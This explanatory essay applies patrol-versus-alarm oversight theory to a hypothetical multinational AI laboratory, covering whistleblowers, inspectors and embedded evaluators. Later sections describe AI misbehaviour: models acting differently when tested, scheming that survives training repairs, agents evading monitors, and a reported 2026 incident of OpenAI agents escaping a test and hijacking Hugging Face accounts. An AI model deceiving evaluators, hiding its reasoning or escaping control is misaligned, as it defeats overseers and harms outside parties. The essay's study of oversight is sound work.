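# Police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight of a multinational AI laboratory by its member governments

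## The joint laboratory and the two ways of overseeing it

Police-patrol oversight and fire-alarm oversight are two ways for a body that has delegated a task to find out how the work is going. In police-patrol oversight, or patrol, the overseer examines the organisation's activities whether or not anyone has complained. In fire-alarm oversight, or alarm, the overseer sets up rules and channels through which others can report trouble, and acts when they do. Political scientists coined both terms to describe how the United States Congress oversees government agencies. A joint laboratory would be an AI developer that several governments found, fund and oversee together, and its owners would face the same choice between patrol and alarm. No such laboratory exists, though researchers have drawn up plans for one.

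Suppose such a laboratory existed and its research leads were about to start a large training run, the long computation in which a new model acquires its abilities. The safety plan requires them to pause the run twice to test the partly trained model for dangerous skills. They are behind schedule, the last round of tests found nothing, and each pause leaves very expensive chips idle, so they remove both pauses and start the run. They may be right that the tests are unnecessary. The member governments, which make decisions about the laboratory in a council, do not know about the change. The council next meets in seven weeks, and even if someone sent the delegates the run's configuration files now, most of them could not tell what was missing.

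Political scientists call the governments in this story the principal and the laboratory the agent. In *The Bureaucracy*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, Magazinnik (2020) defines the principal as the party that delegates a task and the agent as the party that carries it out. She adds that the principal can never monitor the agent perfectly, because perfect monitoring is infeasible or too expensive. Economists call it moral hazard when an agent behaves worse after the contract is signed, like a driver who grows reckless after buying insurance. The two missing test stops fit that description fairly well, because the staff get their model sooner while the governments and their populations bear most of the added risk.

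The council in the story does not know that the run has started, and it would not understand what starting it in this way means. The second gap is the expertise asymmetry, in which the laboratory's staff understand its systems and their risks far better than the governments that oversee it. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, emphasize the agent's side of this gap, which they call "hidden knowledge". They argue that a legislature can keep every formal power to reward and punish an agency and still abdicate in practice, and that this happens exactly when the agency knows so much more than the legislators that they cannot tell its beneficial acts from its harmful ones.

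In their formal model, policies are points on a line from 0 to 1. The existing policy is at *sq*, the agent's proposal at *o*, and the principal's favourite outcome at *P*. The principal wants whichever policy is closer to *P*, so it should accept the proposal when |*o* − *P*| < |*sq* − *P*|. But it may not know where *o* is. As an invented example, the line could measure how much risk the laboratory runs, with the council's ideal at 0.3 and current practice at 0.2. A proposal at 0.35 would suit the council better than current practice, and one at 0.8 would be far worse. If the council cannot tell those two proposals apart, it has no good way of deciding when to use its veto.

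In one respect the joint laboratory is a harder case than the one Lupia and McCubbins model. Their game starts when the agent has put a proposal in front of the principal, but the research leads in the story began without proposing anything. A rule that staff must ask before starting a run would recreate the situation in the model, and the council would still have to judge the request.

### Patrols and alarms

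The terms "police patrol" and "fire alarm" come from McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, in the *American Journal of Political Science*. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), the handbook that Congress's research staff write for its members, still uses their definitions. On a patrol, Congress "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" on its own initiative, to find and remedy violations of its goals and to discourage further ones by being seen to look. Magazinnik describes this as "centralized, active, and direct" and lists its typical activities as reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings. The Congressional Research Service's example is the annual hearings at which appropriations subcommittees question agency heads about their budgets. At a joint laboratory,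 a patrol could mean anything from a yearly visit to an official with a desk beside the training team. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its models, records and staff, would also be a form of patrol.

Under that definition, a patrol examines only a sample of the laboratory's activity, and the two missing test stops might be in the part it doesn't examine. Lupia and McCubbins make patrols look more reliable than they are by assuming that a principal who monitors directly learns the true state of the world with certainty. An inspector at an AI laboratory might put in all the required effort, read the right file and still not understand what it implied.

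Under the 1984 definition of fire-alarm oversight, Congress establishes "a system of rules, procedures, and informal practices" that lets citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, charge it with violating Congress's goals, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. The Congressional Research Service illustrates this with the events of 2014 at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former American soldiers. CNN and the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that patients were waiting a very long time for care at some facilities and that some had died while on the waiting lists. Congress then investigated and passed legislation. The example mixes the two kinds of oversight, because the inspector general, who helped raise the alarm, is a standing investigator whose regular work is a form of patrol. The alarm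 did lead Congress to act, but only after people had died.

McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reason to prefer alarms, largely because other people then spend the time and money on watching. But alarms still require the overseer to act. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on Lupia and McCubbins's model, points out that when the legislature writes the agency's administrative arrangements, it decides how hard it is to sound an alarm and can make access easier for the groups it wants to help. According to Magazinnik, an alarm system has to provide access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help for scattered people who want to act together.

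A joint laboratory would start with none of these. Its staff would probably work under strict secrecy rules. International organisations are commonly immune from suits in national courts, so any right to challenge the laboratory's decisions would have to come from its founding treaty. Somebody on the council's side would need the security clearance to hear a complaint and enough technical knowledge to understand it. The system would also need upkeep, because it could fail if the official who takes complaints leaves, or if the first engineer to complain finds her career stalled and her colleagues decide not to come forward.

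There is some disagreement about who counts as an alarm. In the 1984 definition it is citizens and interest groups, people outside the agency. Lupia and McCubbins draw the line more widely. A legislator, they write, can learn about an agency by monitoring it directly, by relying on the agency's own report, or by hearing from a knowledgeable third party, and they count both kinds of report as alarms. Each source of information has a serious drawback:

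- Direct monitoring eats up time and effort, and it gives back some of the gains from specialisation that were the reason to delegate at all.
- The agent has the information but may be reluctant to part with it.
- A third party has interests of its own and may misrepresent what the agent is doing.

An engineer who bypasses her managers and writes to the council fits none of these neatly, because she is part of the agent she informs against. Hers may well be the most important case for a secretive laboratory, and it seems sensible to count her warning as an alarm.

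### Two proposals for a joint laboratory

The most detailed recent plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people can do, and more cheaply. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The plan models the project on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries that the semiconductor supply chain depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Voting power would be based on equity, except that companies would get no votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent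 of the equity, the other founders would hold 15 per cent between them, and countries and companies that join or cooperate later would share the rest.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (the draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the second condition). These include the choice of company to build the system, the constraints on the values the AI is trained to follow, the date of deployment and the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who holds them to run it). Starting a training run is not on the list, so it would need only a simple majority. The question might not reach the governments at all, because the project would contract the development work out to one or more companies. The company's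 staff would have to tell the project's management about the two missing test stops, and the management would have to tell the council.

Forethought's proposal would give the founding governments strong powers over the project. Their leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would take two thirds of the founders. Forethought intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project for itself. But a government would have no reason to use them unless it knew something was wrong. The draft treaty also commits the project to a responsible scaling policy, which is the AI industry's term for a written commitment to have certain safeguards in place before working on more capable models. The research leads in the story may have broken such a policy. But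 the proposal contains no arrangement for inspection, reporting or complaints inside the project, so it is unclear how the council would find out.

The second plan, *Building CERN for AI*, which the think tank Centre for Future Generations published early in 2025, takes up European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's call for an AI counterpart to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. The laboratory's first members would be the states of the European Union and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The Centre puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The member countries would keep ultimate control through a Member Representative Board. Two independent expert boards, one for Mission Alignment and one for Scaling & Deployment, would check that the work keeps to the institution's goals and values,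 with what the Centre calls public feedback loops.

That comes closer to explaining how governments would learn about risky choices, because it puts people with technical knowledge between the researchers and the member states. How much the boards would learn depends on what they are allowed to see and when. The Centre also wants to give programme directors "extensive freedom" and avoid bureaucratic bottlenecks, aims that are in tension with close inspection.

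This freedom may be hard to withhold. Magazinnik's slides summarise a formal model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which a government cannot match private salaries. People in the model acquire expertise only if it earns them discretion over policy, and only "zealots", who care strongly about the outcome, want discretion that much, so no expert is neutral. If the model applies to a joint laboratory, the people who best understood a training run would also have firm views on whether it should go ahead. The Centre's plan to pay competitive salaries would relax the model's main assumption, though well-paid AI researchers can have firm views too.

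### From the design of a training run to release

Neither proposal identifies who could notice a risky choice at each stage of the work. The analysis below is an inference from how AI developers generally operate and from the terms of the two plans.

The work begins with the design of the training run. A fairly small group decides the size of the model, the data, the training method, the tests along the way and the results that would make them stop. In the story, this is the stage at which someone deletes the safeguard from a planning document. The leads know, and so do the safety staff if the leads consulted them, but outsiders see almost nothing. The governments would at least know that a big run was coming, because they would be paying for it. Forethought wants to sell equity in stages to finance successive runs, each perhaps three or ten times larger than it would otherwise be. But a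 budget request gives the size of a run and need not include the tests or the results that would stop it.

Once training starts, more employees are involved. The engineers who keep the computers running see the model's progress, the faults and any test results, and some of them would notice that training had not been paused for testing. A government that hosts a data centre could probably tell from its electricity use that a large computation was under way. Forethought proposes spreading the data centres over the founding countries, with half of the computing power in the United States, so several governments would be in that position, but electricity use would not show them the state of the safeguards.

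The next stage is internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it, often before any public release. Staff may use the new model to write code, run experiments or help design its successor. Many employees now work with it daily and can notice odd behaviour, so this stage has the most potential witnesses inside the laboratory. People outside would notice something only if the system's actions reached beyond the laboratory. Forethought's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model but does not specify whether internal use counts. If it does not, the laboratory could use a very capable system for months without a special vote. That would be an odd gap, given Forethought's concern about AI that speeds up AI research. Members who want to train their own model above 10²⁷ FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations used in training) would have to accept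 oversight to verify that it was not gaining the ability to automate such research, but there is no equivalent check on the project itself.

Once the model is released outside the laboratory, customers, academics and rival developers can finally probe it, and people it harms can complain. The 1984 definition of an alarm assumes this setting, in which affected citizens can see a decision and object to it. Forethought's voting rules are also strictest at this stage. But if the laboratory has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. Some of the harm that the struck-out tests gave the council reason to fear could already have happened during internal deployment, before any outsider had used the model.

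Only a few people could therefore raise an alarm about the missing test stops at the start, and many could do so only late, when there may be less left to prevent. The definitions do not settle whether this favours patrols. That depends on whether one of the few who knew at the start would have told the council, whether the council would have believed her, and whether it would have heard while stopping the run could still help. An inspector based in the building might have caught the deletion, or might have read the new plan and thought it normal. Even if the council had learned in time, it would have had to agree to halt an expensive run, and one member held more than half of the votes.

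## The case for relying on alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz argued in 1984 that critics who accused the US Congress of neglecting oversight had looked only for patrols. These critics had long complained that committees seemed to put little effort into checking on agencies, and concluded that the agencies were out of control. But if people with a grievance reliably bring it to Congress, a committee may control its agencies even if it seldom looks for problems. The council of a joint laboratory could make the same argument for leaving the research leads alone until somebody objects.

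### Why leave the watching to others

According to Magazinnik, the argument for alarms assumes that members of Congress seek re-election and so look for credit and avoid blame, that they can choose either kind of oversight, and that the agencies act as their agents. Patrols suit such members badly because they take up the members' own time and their staff's, mostly on activity with nothing wrong in it. *Abdication or Delegation?* (McCubbins 1999), a later restatement of the case, adds that a patrol may turn up faults that no constituent cares about, so fixing them wins no votes. A complaint comes from a constituent who will be grateful for help.

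Patrols also miss things, because they cover only a sample. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the laboratory changes its safety plans 400 times a year and the council's inspectors can read 40 of the changes. They have one chance in ten of reading the change that removed the two test stops. Suppose also that three engineers noticed the deletion and that each independently has one chance in five of telling the council. The chance that at least one tells the council is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. This calculation somewhat overstates the chance of a report, since three engineers who fear the same manager may all keep quiet. But an engineer who reports the deletion can tell the council which file to open.

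Leaving the monitoring to others could save more at a laboratory than in Washington, because the laboratory's engineers already read the configuration files as part of their jobs, while interest groups in Washington have to hire lawyers to read draft regulations. McCubbins thinks alarms are also likely to secure better compliance, because the rewards and punishments that follow a complaint target a particular decision.

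Hall and Miler (2008) point out that good procedures reduce but do not eliminate the need for legislators to step in after an agency has acted. They also note that political scientists know far less about when individual legislators choose to step in than about the procedures.

### Making the agency announce its plans

People can complain only about what they know. An agency that moves first can present Congress with a finished policy whose supporters have already mobilised, and Congress then has to pass a new law to undo it. McCubbins and the political economists Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that Congress uses procedure to stop agencies from acting by surprise.

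McCubbins's main example is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It requires an agency to announce that it is considering an issue, invite comments from everyone with an interest, address their evidence explicitly, and show how its decision follows from that evidence. McCubbins argues that these rules help Congress in several ways. The agency has to reveal its intentions well before it decides. Politicians learn from the comments who cares about the matter and how much, since taking part is expensive. Rules against private contacts deter secret deals. And at any point an interested group can gather what it needs to sound an alarm.

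Congress can also decide who bears the burden of proof. An American drug company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. For industrial chemicals, Congress in 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove that a substance was hazardous before regulating it. McCubbins reports that fewer new drugs reach the market in America than in other countries, and that the agency had been unable to regulate any of the roughly 50,000 chemicals under its authority, except those that posed an imminent risk.

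Under rules of this kind, the research leads in the story of the missing test stops would have to file a notice that they planned to drop both stops, wait for comments from people with the right clearance, and answer them in writing. The engineer would not have to leak anything. If the founding treaty also put the burden of proof on the laboratory, the leads would have to show that one clean round of tests made the next two unnecessary. With the burden on the council, the delegates would instead have to show that the run was dangerous, which they are in no position to do.

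One reason to doubt that procedure works this smoothly comes from the political scientist Rachel Potter. As Magazinnik summarises her objection, agencies adapt to the procedures that politicians impose on them, and they still have the advantage of moving first. The Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, runs to more than 2,400 pages but does not settle whether women must pay for contraception. The Department of Health and Human Services settled that with its own rule. Research leads could do something similar by deciding which changes to a training plan are important enough to need a notice.

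*Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines who benefited from commenting on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, pays to physicians. The agency responded more to physicians who expected their fees to fall than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. The opposite would be expected if Congress had successfully tilted the procedure towards the groups it wanted to help. Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways, but the people with something to lose seem to have made the most effective use of the procedure.

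### When an inexpert council can believe an engineer

Suppose the engineer does write to the council, reporting that the leads have skipped a safety test and that the new plan is worse than current practice. The delegates cannot judge the plan themselves. McCubbins does not think this defeats oversight, because in his view legislators have plenty of sources of information and mainly struggle to know which ones are accurate. They can do without the technical details if they can work out whether to trust their source.

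Lupia and McCubbins model when a principal can learn from an informant. The informant knows where the agent's proposal lies and tells the principal that it is either better or worse than the existing policy. She may lie. With probability *v*, a third party called the verifier then reveals the truth. The principal can also spend resources to find out for itself before it accepts or rejects the proposal. Four conditions can help the principal learn from the message: shared interests with the informant, a penalty for lying, costly action and the chance of verification. Outside a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but if all four are missing, the principal learns nothing from the message.

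The council can treat the engineer's report as true if it knows she shares its goals, and should ignore it if it knows she wants the opposite. Cases in between are harder. Bawn thinks that in regulation, the groups that sound alarms tend to hold more extreme views than either the legislature or the agency. An overseer may stop listening to them. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) describes a model of American appeal courts in which a dissenting judge acts as the alarm for the Supreme Court. A dissenter with extreme views protests so often about small deviations that the higher court ignores her. The council might likewise ignore an engineer who opposed the whole project. It would find an engineer whose bonus depended on finishing the run easier to believe, since her warning would go against her own interest.

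**A penalty for lying.** A modest penalty deters people with petty grievances from lying but does little to deter people with strong convictions. In the model, the informant suffers a penalty *t* only if the verifier exposes her lie, which happens with probability *v*, so the expected penalty is *t* × *v*. In the earlier example, the council's ideal level of risk is 0.3 and current practice is 0.2. If the penalty is 0.5 on the same scale and a lie has a one in ten chance of being exposed, the engineer's expected penalty is 0.05. The most she can gain by changing the council's decision is the distance between the new plan and current practice, so she will not lie about any plan between 0.15 and 0.25. When she says the plan is worse, the council can therefore rule out everything from 0.2 to 0.25, where the plan would be a slight improvement. It cannot rule out a plan at 0.35, which it would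 also like, because an engineer who hated all risk would gain about 0.15 by stopping it.

In the formal model, the agent bears the cost of acting. If making a proposal is burdensome, the principal can infer that the agent wants a substantial change, because a small one would not be worth the trouble. The council can infer very little this way at the laboratory, since deleting two pauses saves the leads money. The reasoning does apply to the engineer. If she stands to lose evenings, goodwill and perhaps a promotion by complaining, she will probably do it only over something serious. But Prendergast (2003) notes in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* that if complaining is too burdensome nobody complains, and if it is too easy everyone who dislikes a decision complains, so the overseer learns nothing in either case. Legal protection for whistleblowers makes complaining easier and could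 in principle make it too easy, though that is a fairly remote worry with a secretive laboratory.

**The chance of verification.** This seems to me the condition that the engineer's report meets best, at least in part.

Anyone with access to the logs can check in an afternoon whether the run paused for testing. It is much harder to check whether the missing test mattered. Cameron and Gordon reach a related conclusion about elections, where a challenger's accusations inform voters only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls the accusations fake and many people disregard them. Lupia and McCubbins suggest that an overseer can create a verifier by bringing in a second informant who is known to disagree with the first. The research leads would serve quite well here, because they want the run to continue and would quickly expose any exaggeration.

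### The errors nobody reports

The discussion so far has covered alarms that somebody chooses to sound, but in Prendergast's model some errors give nobody a reason to sound one. An official decides whether to give an applicant a benefit, such as a medical procedure or a residence permit. The applicant knows whether he should get it, but the official has only an imperfect signal, and her superior can find out only by paying for an investigation. The official loses money if the investigation shows that she was wrong. An applicant who is wrongly refused will complain, but one who is wrongly approved will keep quiet and enjoy the benefit. Cameron and Gordon compare this to students, who go to the professor about a surprisingly low grade but not about a surprisingly high one.

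At the joint laboratory, the official could be a safety office that rules on research teams' requests to skip a test. If the office receives 100 requests, half of them harmless and half dangerous, and judges four in five of each kind correctly, it will wrongly refuse 10 harmless requests and wrongly approve 10 dangerous ones. The teams complain about the 10 refusals, and the council hears of no other mistakes, so it concludes that the office is too cautious. The office notices that every investigation starts with a refusal. If it approved all 100 requests, it would make 50 mistakes and the council would receive no complaints.

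The office can drift in that direction without being lazy or corrupt. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models officials who are otherwise public-spirited but dislike criticism, and so make the decisions that keep interest groups quiet.

The member governments might not correct the drift, because they all gain from faster progress. Each has paid for a share of the laboratory and wants its return. If the safety office delays a run, all of them will hear about it and some will protest, but if it wrongly approves one, they get their model sooner. The comparison with Prendergast's applicants is imperfect, since a government would also suffer if the run ended in disaster and would presumably object if it understood the danger. But his applicants know when an official has made a mistake in their favour, and the governments would not. The people who would know are mostly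 the research teams that asked for the approval.

Prendergast concludes that a superior should ignore some justified complaints and investigate more of the cases without complaints than would otherwise be worth the money. Both measures make it safer for the official to refuse. The second is effectively a patrol, so his remedy for the faults of a complaint system includes a good deal of direct inspection. He also finds that officials who fear complaints take longer to decide because they want to be more certain. He counts this as a waste, though at an AI laboratory some extra delay might be welcome. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, describes another correction, in which agencies tend to hire officials who are biased against the people they deal with. On that logic, the council should staff its safety office with people who are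 inclined to refuse.

Lopsided complaints can distort the overseer's behaviour as well as the official's. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, consider a politician who knows less than the agency and relies on information from the media, interest groups and constituents. If that information flows unevenly, her rules for when to intervene become uneven too. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, argue that regulation becomes biased and inconsistent when the politician's tools are simple and her information is coarse compared with the complexity of what the agency regulates. A council with a veto and a one-line complaint about a skipped test would fit that description. It might be too lenient for years, while most complaints were about delay, and then stop harmless work along with dangerous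 work after one well-publicised accident.

### Whether Congress relies on alarms

If alarms are as attractive as McCubbins and Schwartz believed, Congress would be expected to use them more than patrols. McCubbins wrote in 1999 that recent research had shown fire-alarm oversight to be the most common type in Congress, but he named no study and gave no figures. Members of Congress do have an incentive to prefer alarms. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's view that oversight takes time and effort for little electoral reward, but adds that fire-alarm oversight makes headlines.

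Other political scientists think Congress patrols a great deal. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) write that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, citing Joel Aberbach's research from 1990 onwards and a 2013 article by Steven Balla and Christopher Deering. They also accept that committees often respond to alarms, so they treat patrols and alarms as compatible.

*Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023) gives the fullest recent counts of congressional oversight. It covers the two committees with the broadest oversight powers, one in the House and one in the Senate, from 1999 to 2021. The committees held 3,061 oversight hearings, 2,140 of them in the House. They published 744 oversight reports and received 6,248 documents from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and evaluates agencies for Congress. Only 309 of the committees' reports,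 about 42 per cent, had any connection to a hearing. Most earlier studies, including Balla and Deering's, used hearings to measure oversight as a whole, so they probably missed much of what committees did outside hearings.

These numbers make it hard to argue that Congress does little oversight. They do not show how much of it is patrol, because Selin and Moore did not sort the hearings, reports and documents by what prompted them. Two of their cases illustrate the difficulty. In 2019 ProPublica exposed a secret Facebook group in which Border Patrol agents joked about migrants' deaths. The House committee opened an investigation, read the posts and emails, and reported more than two years later that the agency had known of the misconduct for years. The inquiry began with a journalist's alarm, but much of it was the kind of document reading that a patrol involves. In 2011 a Senate subcommittee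 held a hearing on whether food service contractors were overcharging the government. Its chair, Claire McCaskill, remarked on the empty seats and said the hearing would not make breaking news. Legislators who cared only about headlines would probably not have held it, though Congress did change the contracting rules shortly afterwards.

The GAO's documents are also hard to classify. The office routinely audits agencies, as a patrol would, but Lupia and McCubbins list it among the verifiers that Congress has created, which would make it part of what keeps reports honest in an alarm system. The House committee received an average of 271 GAO documents a year under its chair at the start of the period and 87 a year at the end. Selin and Moore suggest that journalists and watchdog groups may now supply some of what the GAO used to, which would be a shift from patrols towards alarms.

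### What the defenders can answer

Defenders of alarms argue that an effective alarm may seldom ring, because officials who expect a complaint will avoid causing one. Weingast calls Congress's power to punish "the big club behind the door". McCubbins cites a study by Weingast and Mark Moran in which the Federal Trade Commission changed the mix of cases it pursued after the membership of its Senate committee changed. He takes this as evidence that agencies follow shifts in Congress without being forced to. Selin and Moore, looking at the wider record, find little evidence that reviewing agencies' work makes them more responsive. A quiet agency may also be hiding something, and from the outside it would look the same as an obedient one. The research leads will be deterred only if they expect that somebody who knows about the missing tests would tell the council.

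Prendergast's objection is harder to answer, partly because the original argument was about what serves legislators. McCubbins says that members of Congress suffer no political harm when some of the affected groups don't take part in an agency's proceedings, since scattered groups that stay silent seldom affect elections. Politicians can sensibly ration their attention this way, but it would be a poor way to govern a laboratory whose worst mistakes could harm people who had never heard of the training run.

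Still, an overseer can pay somebody to object. Lupia and McCubbins mention that some American agencies have offices of consumers' counsel, which give citizens money to challenge the agency's proposals in court. The founding treaty of a joint laboratory could set up a similar office, with its own engineers and a duty to argue against every request to skip a test. This office would be the complainant missing from Prendergast's model. But it could not rely on tips about mistaken approvals, since the people who knew of them would have no reason to report them. Its engineers would have to review the approvals themselves, so the council would be paying for something very close to a patrol.

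## The case for continuous inspection

If a council pays engineers to review approvals that nobody has complained about, it could also let them examine the rest of the laboratory's work. Supporters of patrols would allow this from the beginning. They point to how governments supervise banks and nuclear plants, and to several accidents in 2026 that happened while AI companies were still testing their models.

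Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, makes the legal argument for supervising private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He uses "regulatory supervision" to mean that a government gives its staff both the power to gather information and considerable discretion. He does not recommend this for most industries, because supervisors hold real power, sometimes with little accountability. A government should supervise only if no other kind of regulation can achieve its objective, the objective matters more than the risk of giving public servants so much discretion, and supervision could work. Wills believes that supervising frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, meets these conditions, and that no other form of regulation can avoid the dangers of AI without also losing much of the benefit.

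Information rights and discretion are hard to separate, because an inspector who may ask for more than the standard reports has to decide what to ask for. She also needs some influence over what happens next, or she could only report a disaster as it developed. Wills suggests that supervisors should be able to "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" the deployment of a model.

If a fixed rule had required the research leads in the story to stop their training run twice for testing, they could have obeyed it by giving a very easy test each time. An official with only a checklist would have to pass the run, but one with discretion could ask why the tests had become easier and hold up the run until she got an answer.

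### Why governments supervise banks and nuclear plants this way

Dedicated continuous supervision is a more demanding version of the same idea. Supervisors receive information throughout the year instead of waiting for an annual examination, and the same staff stay with one firm long enough to learn how it works. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a separate team of 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, each with a permanent office at one site. Continuous supervision can also be done from outside the firm. Some American examiners work permanently inside large banks, while British regulators mostly supervise banks from their own offices.

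Finance and nuclear power are the only industries with full continuous inspection, and supporters think frontier AI resembles them in the relevant ways. A large bank is so complex that keeping up with it takes several people working full-time, and AI developers do not fully understand their own models. Banking and AI also change quickly. A regulator can examine most new products closely before sale and then check the factory occasionally. But a bank can collapse between scheduled examinations, and an AI developer can start using a dangerous model internally at any time. Banks also have a history of following the letter of their reporting rules while ignoring the purpose. It is less clear that AI companies would do this, although they have a lot of money at stake.

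Continuous inspection is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents would do great damage and there are few firms to inspect. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and three to six frontier AI companies. A joint laboratory would be a single organisation, so it would meet the second condition even more easily.

Two industries are not much to generalise from, and governments may have adopted close supervision because accidents in these industries frightened voters. Banks and nuclear plants also have agreed measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core, but AI has no equivalent. Supporters reply that this makes flexible supervision more attractive, since nobody knows what a fixed rule should require. That seems right as a point against fixed rules, but the inspector would still have to persuade the council that a run was too risky without a number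 that everyone accepted.

### Testing a finished model comes too late

Outsiders who test AI models have usually received the final checkpoint, a saved copy of the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It thinks some of the most severe risks arise during internal deployment, when a model with the wrong goals might run copies of itself without permission or sabotage the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model, and outsiders cannot check these if they have only the finished model.

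The finished model may behave well during a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warned that a deceptive system with this ability could look harmless to evaluators and act differently once in use.

Apollo's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. At that point in development, OpenAI had no finished product to send to outside testers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the site's servers as early as 13 May. An inspector who noticed this at once would have had about two months to prevent the larger attack. But OpenAI itself missed the activity at the time, and an independent researcher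 revealed it months later. An inspector with continuous access could have seen the warning, but might have missed it too.

The argument also applies to training, before a model is deployed internally. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model can pass every test of its final version if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody can follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. Partway through training, the same model might have been clumsier, or its reasoning easier to read. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this but thinks the scenario is likely. It also hopes to carry out training-run assessments, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

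The stops for testing in the story were meant to catch dangerous skills, whereas Apollo worries about a model's goals. Both kinds of test need a copy of the model from partway through training. When the research leads removed the stops, they also removed the obvious times to inspect the model.

### What the inspectors would do and read

The design below is an inference from bank supervision and from proposals for AI companies. Suppose the council hires 20 inspectors, most of them engineers, and gives them desks in the laboratory and accounts on its computer systems. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies to give evaluators the same access as the senior employees who assess comparable risks, and to let them talk to staff one on one. The council's inspectors would need at least that much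 access to systems and staff.

Much of the inspectors' information could arrive automatically. Large American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the body that polices American securities dealers uses software to search trading reports for signs of manipulation. The laboratory could send a similar feed of test results, security alerts and changes to training plans. In the earlier example, the inspectors could read only 40 of a year's 400 changes. If software picked out every change that dropped or shortened a test, and there were 30, the inspectors could read them all. Research leads who knew about the filter might substitute easier tests instead of dropping or shortening them.

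The inspectors would also attend planning meetings and ask unscheduled questions. Bank supervisors ask things like "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", which a manager cannot answer with a standard report. A few times a year, the inspectors would spend several weeks on one subject, perhaps by repeating a safety test whose result had surprised them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests looking more closely when a model in training overtakes the best earlier ones, when developers give a system new tools, or when outside research makes new abilities available to the system's users.

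The inspectors would read different documents as the work progressed. While the leads were designing a run, the inspectors would read the training plan and every revision to it, the list of results that would make the leads stop the run, and the safety staff's comments.

During training, inspectors could examine the three kinds of evidence that Apollo Research distinguishes. They could query intermediate checkpoints directly. They could read the training data, including the model's tasks and the rules for rewarding it, to see whether training had encouraged bad behaviour. They could also read a record of each time the leads saw a problem and changed something in response.

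That last record matters because a series of reasonable repairs can hide a problem. Suppose a model's written reasoning starts to include plans to deceive its users, and the engineers train it on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. If they do this enough times, the model may keep the plans but stop writing them down. The final model would look fine, and each repair might too, so only someone who had seen the whole series would have reason to worry. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much repair of this kind is too much.

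Once staff began using the model, the inspectors would examine the logs of its actions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that evaluators check whether automatic monitors cover the important activity of a company's AI agents, whether staff follow up the alerts, and whether the agents can get around the limits on their actions. It gives the example of a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring that the evaluation group METR thought would be very hard to spot without knowing the company's infrastructure.

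Before a release, the inspectors could use all of this to check the laboratory's own safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer should be able to make:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
- It never tried during internal deployment.
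- The developers would have detected the reasoning behind an attempt.

Only the second claim is mainly about tests of the model. An inspector who arrived a week before release would have to rely on the laboratory's own account for much of what the other claims cover.

The inspectors would also need someone to report their concerns to. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with serious or unresolved concerns going to the company's board and, if that fails, to a government body. At the joint laboratory, an inspector might take a concern to the head of safety, then to the director, and then to the council. The council in the story does not meet for seven weeks, so the inspector would need the power to delay a run until it could. A delay of ten working days might be enough for an emergency meeting, but the power would be weak if the council could not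 meet that quickly.

### Officials or outside evaluators

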